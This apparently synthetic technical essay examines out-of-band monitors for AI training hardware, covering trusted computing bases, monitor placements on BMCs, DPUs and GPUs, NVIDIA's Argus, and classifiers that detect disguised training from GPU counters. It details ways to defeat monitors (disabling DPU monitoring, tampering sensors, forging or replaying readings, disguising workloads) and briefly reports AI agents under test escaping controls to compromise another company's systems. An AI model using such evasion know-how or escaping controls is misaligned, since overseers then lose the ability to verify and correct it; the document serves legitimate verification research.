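# Out-of-band monitoring of AI training hardware and the size of its trusted computing base

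## Training servers, their privilege layers and what a monitor must trust

An out-of-band monitor is a device that watches a computer through a processor, memory and network connection that the computer's own operating system does not control. Server makers already build such devices into data-center machines so that technicians can restart and repair the machines remotely. People who work on AI governance are interested in also using them to give outsiders evidence of what a large AI training cluster has been doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes hardware that could report how much computation a developer has used, which chips it has wired together and where the chips are. One reason it gives for such hardware is that developers who cannot check on one another will each suspect the others of breaking any shared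 rule, and will race.

The operator runs the hardware, and the verifier wants proof of how it is used. A monitoring program that runs as ordinary software on the server is of little use to the verifier, because whoever administers the server can alter the program or its output. Moving the monitor out of the operating system's reach solves that problem, but the verifier must then also trust firmware (the low-level code that runs a chip), the keys manufacturers use to sign that code, and the chips themselves. Whether this is a good trade depends on how the training server is built.

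### One server, several computers

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a fairly typical training server. It has eight B300 GPUs, which do most of the AI computation and have 288 GB of memory each. Two Intel Xeon processors run the operating system, two NVSwitch chips link the GPUs to one another, and eight network cards connect them to the rest of the cluster at 800 Gb/s each.

The two Xeons, with their operating system and software, make up the host. Software on the host runs in privilege layers. Each layer can read or change what runs above it and is designed to be protected from it. The training program runs in the top layer and controls little beyond its own memory and the work it sends to the GPUs. Below it is the operating system's kernel, here a version of Linux. Kernel code can bypass any security check in the system, so de Matos and Ahvenjärvi (2022), in *seL4 Microkernel for virtualization use-cases*,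 count all of it as trusted, whether or not it deserves to be. The kernel also contains NVIDIA's GPU driver. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), such drivers allocate the GPU's resources, schedule its tasks and adjust its voltage to the workload. Administrators normally check how busy the GPUs are with a tool called nvidia-smi, which uses the same driver. Lenovo's *Management options* classes the tool as "in-band" for that reason. An intruder who controls the kernel can therefore also control what the administrator sees through nvidia-smi.

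A cloud provider that divides a server among customers puts a hypervisor below the customers' kernels. The hypervisor gives each customer a virtual machine, has direct access to the hardware and can usually read the memory of all of them. The boot firmware is the deepest layer on the host. It starts the processors and loads everything else, and part of it stays active afterwards in System Management Mode, a processor state that the operating system cannot normally inspect.

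Each GPU is itself a computer. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the security design of the H100, an older NVIDIA GPU, by intercepting traffic between the chip and the host's drivers and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents. They describe three small management processors alongside the units that do the arithmetic. The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks firmware before other parts of the chip run it. The GPU System Processor initializes the GPU and manages its resources. The third, SEC2, sets up protected memory and signs reports about the device. Some of this is inference, because most of the firmware is closed and NVIDIA's talk and patents conflict on which processor does what. If the B300 has the same three processors, its eight GPUs add twenty-four to the server.

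The host still has some control over them. The System Processor's firmware comes with the driver and is stored as ordinary files on the host's disk. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of its Linux driver manual, also describes a kernel setting that makes the driver run without that firmware, at least on some generations of GPU. But if the signature check works, the host cannot substitute its own firmware.

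Two BlueField-3 data processing units (DPUs) handle the storage and management networks. A DPU is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system, so it can inspect or block the traffic that crosses it without the host's cooperation. Traffic between GPUs in different servers goes through the eight cluster cards instead. Each DPU also has its own controller, which, according to NVIDIA, can cycle the DPU's power, read its temperature and power consumption, and send it a new boot image.

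The last computer in the server is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which manages the server board independently of the host. According to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*, written for the earlier DGX H100 and H200, the BMC can power off or hard-reset the server, provide a remote view of the host's console, update firmware and restore factory settings. NVIDIA labels it "out-of-band system management" in the H100's specifications. On the DGX B300, the BMC sits on a replaceable module and has its own 1 Gb/s network port, separate from the 10 Gb/s port for managing the host. If fewer than three of the server's twelve power supplies are working, the server will not boot, but the BMC stays available.

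The switches in the cluster network, outside the servers, are also computers. In the rack-scale system that Lenovo's page covers, the switch trays have their own Linux operating system and BMC. A switch can measure the traffic between servers or cut a server off, but it cannot observe what happens inside one.

The host's own software is layered in order of privilege, from the training program at the top to the most powerful layer at the bottom, but the server's other components do not fit into this order. The BMC can reset the host and replace its firmware, yet nothing in NVIDIA's list of functions lets it read a GPU's memory. The GPU System Processor controls the GPU but gets its code from the host's disk. The DPU can block the host's storage traffic, and a smaller controller can reboot the DPU. "Moving the monitor down" therefore has no single meaning, because a monitor on the BMC and one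 on the DPU are protected from the host in different ways and can observe different things.

### What "trusted" means

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a claim is everything whose failure could make the claim false. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book, defines the TCB as all the hardware, firmware and software critical to protection, and requires a design in which nobody has to trust the rest. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) also distinguishes the few parts that security depends on from the many that can fail without affecting it.

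Which parts belong to the TCB, and therefore how large it is, depends on the claim being checked. Confidential computing, for example, uses hardware isolation and encryption to support the claim that the cloud provider administering a host cannot read a customer's data. In the NVIDIA design that Gu and colleagues studied, this claim is supposed to hold even if the provider controls the boot firmware and the hypervisor and uses the BMC to attack the GPU, so none of those three is in the TCB. The customer's own virtual machine is in the TCB, because it holds the data before the GPU does and has full rights to configure the GPU. If the claim is instead that a server drew less than 5 kW throughout last week, and the evidence is a log from the BMC, then the TCB includes the BMC, its firmware and the power sensors. It includes the customer's virtual machine only if that machine can influence them.

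Digital signatures can keep storage and networks out of the TCB. Lampson and colleagues point out that a reader can fetch a signed message from an untrusted place and still be sure who signed it. A monitor could likewise send signed readings over the host's own network without the host being able to forge them, though the host could still drop them. Lampson and colleagues ask that a system be "fail-secure", meaning that a faulty untrusted part may cause it to refuse access it should have granted but never to grant access it should have refused. The equivalent for a verifier is to treat missing readings as a possible violation, which is awkward in a data center, where equipment breaks for innocent reasons.

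The classic account of how to build such a trusted part is older than either definition. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer when some of them might be malicious. The central idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson made three demands on it:

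- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is always invoked. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same demands.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied the demands to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day, and it failed all of them. Testers had broken into it several times, most of it ran with the memory checks suspended, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to examine.

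An out-of-band monitor mostly observes and does not grant or refuse access, so it is not strictly a reference monitor, but the same requirements apply. "Always invoked" becomes a requirement for coverage, meaning that no training takes place where the monitor cannot observe it. Anderson also thought that security had little chance of working if engineers added it to a finished system, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use a controller built for restarting servers as a monitor. The reference monitor was never meant to deal with physical attack, because Anderson assumed adequate locks, guards and procedures around the machine. That assumption was reasonable when the Air Force both owned the computers and wanted them secure, but the owner of AI training hardware may want the monitoring to fail.

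Three more terms concern how a chip comes to run the right code and how others can check that it does. A root of trust is the component that all later checks depend on and that nothing else in the system checks. The H100's identity is based on a unique key that NVIDIA burns into fuses during manufacture and that, on Gu and colleagues' reading, only SEC2 can use. Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage runs the next only if the next stage's signature is valid. In the H100, the Foundation Security Processor checks NVIDIA's signatures on the System Processor's firmware before launching it. Attestation is a signed statement by a device about which code it has loaded. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes its use on the H100's generation to confirm a GPU's identity and the authenticity of its firmware. A remote verifier can learn from attestation which code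 is running, but not whether that code has flaws.

### Four adversaries

How much a monitor must withstand depends on who is trying to defeat it. The weakest adversary is a cloud tenant who rents a virtual machine, or sometimes a whole server, and wants to hide from the provider what the machine is used for. The tenant controls the workload and usually an operating system, while the provider keeps control of the BMC, the network and any hypervisor.

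An intruder with administrator rights on the host controls the kernel, the GPU driver and the firmware files on the disk, and can try commands on every device the host can reach, but has no physical access to the hardware. The intruder could also be the AI workload itself. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that in July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

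The operator who owns the hardware is a much harder opponent. Operators of large clusters normally do own them. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, for example, describes a cluster of DGX B300 servers that the customer owns and manages on its own premises. An owner has the BMC's passwords, can remove the module that holds the BMC, and can buy other servers that are not monitored. Gu and colleagues assume an adversary almost this strong, who may reflash the GPU's firmware, move GPUs between virtual machines or remove them from the server. But the design they examine is meant to protect secrets, and its goals exclude availability because whoever controls the host can always deny service. For a customer this means some lost uptime, but it is a serious problem for a verifier, since the simplest attack on a monitor is to switch it off.

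A state with physical access can also open the chips. Gu and colleagues leave this out of scope, arguing that stripping a modern GPU package to probe the connections inside is difficult and very likely to destroy the silicon. O'Gara and colleagues have to consider it because a verification agreement between governments would have states on both sides. They want hardware that withstands well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, and they list resistance to physical tampering among the problems that still need research.

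### The argument for moving a monitor down

The case for putting a monitor below or beside the operating system rests on five premises, and it needs all of them.

1. The host cannot reach the monitor. Someone with full control of the operating system must have no path to the monitor's processor, memory or keys. A separate network port helps, but a BMC sits on the same board as the host it manages and has to exchange signals with it.

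2. The monitor's readings are true. A monitor that nobody has touched will still report falsehoods if its telemetry (the readings of power, temperature, memory use and so on) comes from something the host can influence. The host's driver can change the GPU's voltage, and *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* warns that even the H100 may lack protection for its power-management components.

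3. The monitor's TCB is smaller than the one it replaces, and smaller is safer. These are two separate claims. The Orange Book supports the second by noting that confidence in a TCB gets harder to justify as its code grows. That is a point about how well people can check code, and it does not measure how often attackers get in.

4. The layer that holds the monitor resists attack in practice. Evidence here is lopsided: Anderson observed that when a team of testers fails to break a system, the most anyone can conclude is that its security is unknown, whereas one success is enough to show a flaw.

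5. Something vouches for that layer's own code. A verifier who receives a signed reading needs a reason to believe that the expected firmware produced it, and then a reason to trust whoever signed the firmware.

A tenant or an intruder will mostly try to break the first and fourth premises by looking for a way from the host into the monitor. An owner does not need one, because they can interfere with a sensor or replace the controller, so the second and fifth premises matter most against an owner.

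## What makes a monitor out of band and where it can be placed

The first premise of the argument for moving a monitor down was that the host cannot reach it. For a monitor to count as out of band, four things have to be true of it:

1. It runs on its own processor. If it shares one with the host, whoever controls the host can pause or stop it.
2. It has its own memory, so that software on the host cannot read its keys or change its code.
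3. It has its own network path to the people who read its reports. Without one, the host can drop even signed reports.
4. The host has no administrative control over it. No command from the host can reconfigure the monitor, replace its firmware or switch it off.

The first three depend mostly on hardware, and a buyer can check them against a data sheet. The fourth usually depends on settings, which somebody can change after installation. All four concern only the host, so passing the test gives little protection against an owner, who can log in to the monitor through its management port or unplug it.

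### Hard cases

A program on the host that sends its readings to an outside server fails on all four counts. Even if the server is secure, an intruder on the host controls what the program sends from then on. Sending logs off the machine is still useful, because the intruder cannot alter records that have already arrived.

Confidential computing offers a stronger version. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the UK research agency ARIA, describes monitoring software that runs on the host's processors inside a protected environment. The hardware uses built-in keys to sign a record of the software and data that the machine loads for training. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on products of this kind. The hardware protects the program's memory from the rest of the host, so the second condition holds, but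 the program still shares the host's processor and network. Petrie and Aarne also point out that such a scheme doesn't stop a developer from running other software that keeps no record.

A hypervisor is close to an out-of-band monitor for a customer's virtual machine, because the customer cannot read the hypervisor's memory, intercept its reports or control it. But it is software running on the host's own processors, so an intruder who gets below the virtual machines also controls the monitor. A cloud provider can reasonably use a hypervisor to watch its tenants, but a verifier cannot use one to get evidence about the provider. If a tenant rents a whole server, there may be no hypervisor on it.

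The BMC of a DGX B300 has its own network port, but many servers also allow the BMC to share a port with the host, which saves a cable and a switch port per machine. A BMC that shares a port still has its own processor, memory and network address, but its packets leave through a card that the host also uses. If the host can reconfigure or disable that card, it can cut the BMC off, so a BMC with a shared port fails the third condition. Whether a BMC meets the fourth condition depends on which commands it accepts from the host across the server board, which the later section on management controllers covers.

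A DPU can have its own processors, memory and storage and still fail as an out-of-band monitor, because the host may be able to turn the monitor off. The BlueField-3 card in *SkimROOT* (2025), a system for filtering physics data close to where it is stored, has 16 Arm processors, 32 GB of memory and 128 GB of storage, and runs its own copy of Ubuntu Linux. The host can also log in to it. According to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, BlueField-3 DPUs ship in "DPU mode", in which the Arm processors manage all network traffic to and from the host. NVIDIA classes this mode as "host-trusted" because, by default, an administrator on the host can switch the card to "NIC mode", in which the Arm processors are inactive and the card works as an ordinary network adapter. The switch would stop any monitor running on those processors once the card had reset.

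### Placements inside the server

Petrie and Aarne compare the components that could hold a monitor. They want a guarantee processor, a small auditable chip that checks whether an accelerator's use follows certain rules and can also restrict that use, but it needs much the same access as a monitor. They focus mainly on components that servers already contain, because new ones take so long to arrive. They guess that designers would need one to four years to build security hardware into all the leading accelerators. Based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI, it would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to stop being useful for frontier development.

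The comparison depends largely on whether a component lies on the main data path, the route by which data and instructions enter and leave the accelerator. A monitor on that path handles the traffic itself, while one beside it has to request readings from other components, which gives an attacker more places to falsify them. However, a monitor on the path has to keep up with the traffic without delaying it, and the operator may have to upgrade it whenever the network gets faster.

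Of the places a monitor could run, the GPU's own management processors are closest to the computation. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU, presumably including the three management processors that Gu and colleagues identified. Petrie and Aarne quote a description of one of these, the GPU System Processor, as having "full access to everything in the GPU". A monitor on such a processor could inspect the model's weights in memory while staying outside the main data path, because these processors manage the chip and do not carry its data. Its readings would never have to leave the chip, which makes them harder to tamper with than signals that cross a circuit board.

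Installing a monitor in the GPU's firmware requires NVIDIA's cooperation, because the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. With that cooperation, installation could be quick, since a firmware update needs no new hardware and can reach chips already in use. The verifier would have to trust NVIDIA's code, its signing key and the closed design of the chip. Petrie and Aarne expect auditors to find firmware on a proprietary chip harder to check than a dedicated processor. The GPU processors that would run the monitor also do badly on the four-part test. They have no network port, so their reports would normally leave through the host, which also stores the System Processor's firmware and can sometimes prevent it from loading.

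The BMC is much easier to access but much further from the computation. It already collects information about the server board, including power use. Petrie and Aarne are interested in BMCs on removable modules that follow an industry standard, the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), which puts server management and security functions on a separate card. Operators can use the same module with different motherboards, or replace it without replacing the motherboard if a security problem requires new hardware. NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack-scale system with 72 GPUs, uses a module that has the same electrical connections as the standard one but is about 10% smaller.

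A third party could probably build a monitoring version of this module with little help from the GPU's designer. Installing it should cause little disruption, because the accelerators do not depend on it for speed. The module connects over PCIe, the standard link between a server's processors and its devices. Petrie and Aarne think it may be able to read the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, which holds the model's weights during training. Because the module lies off the main data path, an attacker can falsify its readings more easily than if it were on that path. The verifier has to trust the module's firmware and also the sensors and wiring that deliver the readings.

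A verifier could instead add a new device and leave the existing components unchanged. Each tray of an NVL72 has eight PCIe slots for storage drives, some of which may be free, and NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read GPU memory directly. A monitor in a spare slot could use this to sample the state of a training run. The operator would have to agree to install it, and software on the host would probably have to set up the access, because the host's driver allocates the GPU's memory. The device would also need its own network port, because the slot connects it only to the server.

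Petrie and Aarne list two further limits on this idea. The reads pass through several other components, where a sophisticated attacker may be able to substitute false data. NVIDIA's confidential computing also blocks all reads of GPU memory by third-party devices. This conflict is hard to avoid, because a customer who wants to keep a model secret sees an unknown device reading it as an attack. Petrie and Aarne suggest that NVIDIA may have to change the restriction anyway to make confidential computing efficient across many servers.

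They call the network card a strong candidate and favor it for retrofitting a guarantee processor onto the data path. The card carries traffic between servers and can also read GPU memory. A modern card such as NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 has programmable processors and handles up to 800 Gb/s. Each GPU in a large training run may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, so the flow of data between GPUs is some of the best evidence of what the whole run is doing.

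Most of the data never reaches the network card. For the H100, Petrie and Aarne give capacities of about 3 TB/s between the GPU and its own memory, 900 GB/s over NVLink, which joins the GPUs within a server, and 128 GB/s over PCIe towards the wider network. The PCIe figure is about a seventh of the NVLink figure and a twenty-third of the memory figure. If a model is small enough to train inside one server, very little of the data moved during training will pass through the network card.

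The traffic a monitor can examine also depends on which card holds it. In a DGX B300, a monitor on the two DPUs would miss the training traffic, which goes through the eight cluster cards. Even on the DPU's own links, the Arm processors do not examine every packet. NVIDIA describes a "slow path", in which they process the traffic themselves, and a "fast path", in which they can examine the first packet of a new connection, write a rule for it, and leave the rest to the card's switching hardware. *SkimROOT* also describes a mode in which traffic reaches the host without passing through the DPU's processors, though NVIDIA now considers that mode obsolete for its DPUs.

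An operator can use a network card from a source other than the GPU's manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne cite Amazon, which fits non-NVIDIA cards in its NVL72 systems. This makes NVIDIA's cooperation less essential. However, large cloud companies have their own protocols and custom hardware for network management and encryption, which would be expensive to replace.

The verifier has to trust the card's processors, operating system and firmware. *SADRA* (Rasifard, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2026), a design for enforcing access rules on network cards, also includes in the TCB any management component that can modify the card's security state. With these components trusted, the paper argues, the card can meet two of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor: every request to another machine has to pass its check, and software on the host cannot tamper with it. The paper assumes an adversary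 who controls all the software on the host but leaves physical attacks out of scope, so the result does not extend to an owner who physically tampers with the card.

### DOCA Argus

NVIDIA already distributes a monitor, DOCA Argus, that runs on its BlueField network cards (DPUs) and looks for signs of intrusion on the host. DOCA is NVIDIA's software framework for these cards. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus* download page lists versions from 1.0.0 in September 2025 to 1.5.0 in September 2026, so the product is quite new.

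Argus reads selected parts of the host's memory through direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device copy data over PCIe without the host's processors doing the copying. To interpret the raw bytes, Argus needs a map of where the host's kernel keeps its records, and this map differs between kernel versions. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes automatic detection of the right map. If that fails, an administrator has to build one from the kernel's debugging files and rebuild it after every kernel update. With the map, Argus can turn the bytes into lists of processes, threads, open files and network connections. It scans again after a delay that the administrator sets.

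A policy engine then discards irrelevant data, and Argus sorts the rest into events, such as the start of a new process, and alerts, which call for investigation. Alerts are raised for hidden processes and for program files that were not in the container image, the package of files from which a workload starts. NVIDIA also describes comparing the decoded data with profiles of known attacks. Argus writes its findings to a log on the DPU and can forward them to the operator's security systems, but forwarding is off by default. Argus does not need a monitoring program on the host for any of this.

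NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2025), a deployment guide, includes a demonstration in which an administrator starts a standard program on the host that does nothing for 100 seconds. The log on the DPU then shows the program's name, process number, owner and full command line, along with a SHA-256 hash of its file, which changes if the file does. Argus also flags the program and the standard C library as foreign, although both are ordinary parts of Ubuntu, presumably because nobody had supplied a container image or a list of approved files that included them. An operator can influence what Argus treats as suspicious by supplying such a list.

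The more serious limitation for a verifier of AI training is that Argus takes information only from kernel structures, according to NVIDIA, which presents this as a privacy protection. The log can therefore show that a program with a certain fingerprint ran at a certain time and connected to certain addresses, but not what the GPUs computed. NVIDIA has been widening Argus's coverage. The first guide limited it to hosts with x86 processors, and a later edition of NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* adds Arm-based ones such as NVIDIA's own Grace. The notes for DOCA 3.5, in another edition of *Changes and New Features*, add "key GPU metrics" that need no tool on the host. Their value to a verifier depends on whether Argus gets them from the GPU itself or from records that the host's driver keeps.

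The performance figures are all NVIDIA's own. A 2026 NVIDIA post about the newer BlueField-4 claims DOCA detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than "software-only agentless approaches" and enforces network and file access rules at up to 800 Gb/s. NVIDIA gives no test method for either number. NVIDIA also doesn't compare DOCA's detection speed with that of security software installed on the host, the obvious alternative.

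Nobody outside NVIDIA appears to have published a test of Argus's speed or of the share of attacks it catches. The closest independent work, *In-Network Memory Access* (Farooqi, Hemmatpour and Larsen, 2025), compares ways for hosts and network cards to reach each other's memory. The cards tested included an earlier BlueField with the DMA functions that Argus uses. The paper measures how well data moves, but a verifier would care more about whether the decoded picture is complete and true, which the next section covers.

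### Removing the host's control of the DPU

With the DPU in its default mode, Argus fails the fourth condition. NVIDIA's remedy is a configuration called "zero trust", in which the untrusted party is the host. NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost* documents the tool that sets it up. Afterwards, software on the host can no longer:

- replace the card's firmware freely,
- use the interface that reaches the registers of the card's embedded processors,
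- take ownership of a network port,
- read the card's hardware counters or use its tracer, a debugging function.

The host can also no longer switch the card to NIC mode. With this tool, an administrator must use the DPU's Arm processors to impose or lift the full set of restrictions. NVIDIA also documents a second method that uses the DPU's own BMC. In the deployment guide, the host sees a standard network card, and administrators manage the DPU over a separate out-of-band network.

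This mostly meets the fourth condition, but Argus still depends on one host setting. Servers normally have a unit called the IOMMU that can restrict which parts of memory a device may reach. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service*, a host without virtualization must run with the IOMMU either off or in "passthrough" mode, which lets devices address memory directly. Virtualized hosts must use passthrough. The setting is in the host's kernel, and even the setup in the zero-trust guide requires an administrator to log in to the host, change it and reboot. Whoever administers the host therefore keeps some influence over whether Argus can work. Argus logs an error when it fails to collect the information it needs, so a verifier could treat that error as a possible violation. The required setting also weakens the host's protection against faulty or malicious devices accessing its memory.

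In the guide's example, the administrator logs in to the DPU from the host's command line, which suggests that the host could reach the DPU's management address over the demonstration network. An operator who does not trust the host would also have to block that route.

NVIDIA states that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the policies BlueField enforces. That is plausible for an intruder on the host if the operator has turned on zero trust and separated the networks, but it is false for the operator, whose staff administer the DPUs. The setup software in NVIDIA's guide requires the same root password on the BMC of every DPU it manages. By the standard of Rasifard and colleagues, the software and the password both belong to the TCB of anything Argus reports. The server's BMC can also switch a DPU between DPU mode and NIC mode while zero trust is off, and NVIDIA plans to let it impose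 and lift zero trust.

### AWS Nitro

Amazon Web Services (AWS) also puts security functions on separate cards in its Nitro system. Petrie and Aarne explain that the host offloads security-sensitive operations to a Nitro card, and the network card serves as a hardware-backed boundary that helps isolate virtual machines. Rasifard and colleagues cite Nitro and BlueField as deployed systems that place such functions outside the control of host software.

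A server works just as well without Argus. A Nitro card is harder to leave out because it does work the server needs, so a monitor on such a card would come closer to meeting Anderson's requirement that the check is always invoked. NVIDIA is moving in this direction with DOCA Vault, which intercepts a host's requests for files on network storage and allows or refuses them based on what Argus has found about the requesting process. A storage server cannot do this reliably on its own because it depends on the host to identify the process. Vault has better information, although that information also comes from the host's memory.

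Nitro is a weaker precedent for verification than for security. Amazon runs both the card and the host, and the assumed adversary is a tenant. An outsider who wanted evidence from a Nitro card about Amazon's own training runs would have to trust Amazon to supply it. Petrie and Aarne think cloud providers could serve as trusted intermediaries for some purposes, such as domestic regulation. For an international agreement, they doubt that all the parties would give any one organization such deep access.

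The table covers the four placements. Its last column lists the conditions of the four-part test that each placement would or might fail without special configuration.

| Placement | What it can observe | On the main data path? | Who must cooperate | What the verifier must trust | Weak points on the four-part test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU's management processors | GPU memory and the state of the chip | No, but on the same silicon | GPU manufacturer, to write and sign the firmware | Closed firmware, signing key and chip design | No network path of its own; host supplies some of the firmware |
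| Network card or DPU | Traffic through that card; host and GPU memory by DMA | Yes, for traffic between servers, if it is the card that carries training data | Card's manufacturer or a rival supplier; operator | Card's processors, operating system, firmware and management system | Host can reconfigure a BlueField DPU unless zero trust is on |
| BMC or DC-SCM module | Board readings such as power; possibly GPU memory | No | Module's manufacturer; operator | Module's firmware, sensors and wiring | Network path, if it shares a port; commands accepted from the host |
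| Added PCIe device | GPU memory, unless confidential computing blocks it | No | Operator, and probably the host's GPU driver | The device, and every component its reads pass through | Network path, unless it has its own port |

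## Whether an independent monitor's readings are true

A monitor that the host cannot reach may still report something false. A controller on the server board can run exactly the firmware that its manufacturer signed and still log 3 kW for a server drawing 8 kW, because somebody has tampered with the power sensor. Even a correct log of 8 kW is ambiguous, since the server could have been training a model or answering customers' questions. A verifier who receives a report therefore has three things to establish:

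- Integrity: the monitor is intact, so its code, settings and keys are the ones the verifier expects.
- Genuineness: the reading comes from the right device at the stated time, and nobody has altered, invented or replayed it.
- Interpretation: the reading shows what the verifier takes it to show. A true figure for power or memory use is evidence of training only if training looks different from everything else the hardware might be doing.

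Giving the monitor its own processor and memory helps with integrity. It helps with genuineness only if the readings also bypass the host, and it doesn't help with interpretation. Recent experiments mostly address interpretation, and several assume that the readings are genuine.

### Telling training apart from other work

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether ordinary GPU counters can reveal training even when someone has disguised it. Once a second, they read nine counters from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which nvidia-smi also uses: how busy the compute units are, how busy the memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the compute units and the memory, and PCIe traffic in each direction. None of these exposes a model's weights or training data, and reading them does not measurably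 slow the GPU. An earlier method that relied on a debugging tool added at least 1,200% to the running time.

They recorded 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centers. In 867 of the runs the GPU was training a model, and 421 of those used some disguise. Another 352 ran inference, in which a finished model answers requests. The remaining 185 did other work, such as scientific simulation, rendering or cryptocurrency mining, or left the GPU idle.

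The classifier is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote. It labels each 30-second window of the recordings using up to 166 statistics, such as the average power draw and how regularly the power rises and falls. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after training it on the other four. It labeled 98.2% of the windows correctly, catching 98.9% of the AI training windows and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others.

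The 98.2% covers undisguised work and kinds of disguise that were in the classifier's training data. Rahman and Tajdari also ran a harder test. For each of twenty families of disguises, they removed every example of that family from the training data and then tested the classifier on it. The classifier detected 92.2% of the hidden training on average across all twenty families. Across the eighteen families designed without access to the classifier's inner workings, the average was 95.2% and the lowest result was 59%. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, overstate the average for unfamiliar disguises by giving it as 98.2%.

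The other two families came from the last of five rounds, in which the evader could examine the previous classifier in detail. These disguises evaded that classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier detected every disguise it had been trained on. But when tested on a family it had not been trained on, it detected only 43% of hidden training in one of the two families and 87% in the other.

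Even 43% could be useful over a long training run. If the classifier flagged 43% of one GPU's windows over a week, that GPU would stand out from those it flagged 3% of the time. But the 43% may be an average of variants the classifier nearly always catches and variants it nearly always misses, and a GPU running one of the latter might not stand out.

The results for several GPUs working together are more encouraging, and they matter more because large models need many GPUs. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over the GPUs of one server, even when its training data had not included that family of disguises. When trained on data from eight GPU models, it also identified undisguised work on the ninth more than 99% of the time.

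The tests used only one server with eight GPUs, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework, so the tests did not cover an evader who writes custom GPU code. Rahman and Tajdari also had no recordings of inference systems serving many users at once. This is a serious gap because a large cluster is likely to be doing that kind of work when it isn't training.

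Training a model on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much energy as running inference on it, because training does the same calculation and then a second one, about twice as large, to work out how to adjust the weights. Rahman and Tajdari think no disguise can remove this difference. But none of the nine counters measures how much text the GPU has processed, so a high power reading could mean training or a lot of inference.

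A single snapshot of GPU activity is not enough to show whether the GPU is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and measured how much calculation each did per byte moved to or from memory. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio fell within the range for training, so their classifier looks at how the readings change over time.

### What a 3% false-alarm rate means

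If each 30-second window follows directly on the last, a GPU produces 2,880 windows a day. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a GPU that never runs training would set off about 88 false alarms a day, and a cluster of 10,000 such GPUs would set off about 880,000.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common training is. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, more than half of the runs were training, and 97.4% of the flagged windows were training. If only 1% of a facility's windows contained training, that would be 100 of every 10,000 windows. The classifier would flag about 99 of those and about 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be real.

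A verifier can require stronger evidence before the classifier flags a window, but it will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms, and a cloud provider to accept fewer because each one may annoy a customer.

A verifier can also wait for several flagged windows before raising an alarm. If errors were independent, requiring three flagged windows out of five would cut the false-alarm rate from 306 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000. They probably aren't, because an inference job that resembles training will keep resembling it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the three-out-of-five rule with an external current probe on a single GPU running one small model, and got one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It is hard to say from this how well the rule would work in a busy data center.

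A monitor that raises few alarms may be broken. Kimpson's monitor learns what permitted work looks like from one set of recordings and gets its alarm threshold from another. In one test, the first set contained no idle periods but the second did. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. Kimpson calls this a silent failure because the verifier sees nothing wrong.

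One remedy is to run some known training and check that the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged all of it, and the broken one flagged 0.17%. But passing this check doesn't prove that the monitor will catch all training. In another test, where a little training had contaminated the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor flagged more than 99% of the known training but missed one disguised run completely.

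### Counters read by the host

In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, software on the host read all the counters through NVIDIA's driver, without an independent monitor. The 98.2% therefore measures only how well the readings were interpreted, and it assumes that every reading is genuine.

They did check one counter, the GPU's reported power, against a smart plug at the wall, using a desktop computer with an RTX 5080. For undisguised work, power at the wall rose by 0.97 W for each additional watt the GPU reported. The counter therefore seems fairly accurate on a machine that nobody has tampered with, but the check does not show whether it would be accurate on one whose owner wants to deceive.

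Disguising training changes what the GPU does and usually slows the training down, whereas forging a reading changes only the report. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises and found that they reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. They also point out that software the operator controls could report values it never measured, or replay a recording of permitted work. A better classifier would not catch this, because the forged data would look exactly like data from permitted work.

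Rahman and Tajdari recognize this and attach three hardware conditions to their results:

1. A protected read path. The monitor must get the counter values from a source that the adversary cannot alter, such as a protected area within the GPU's firmware.
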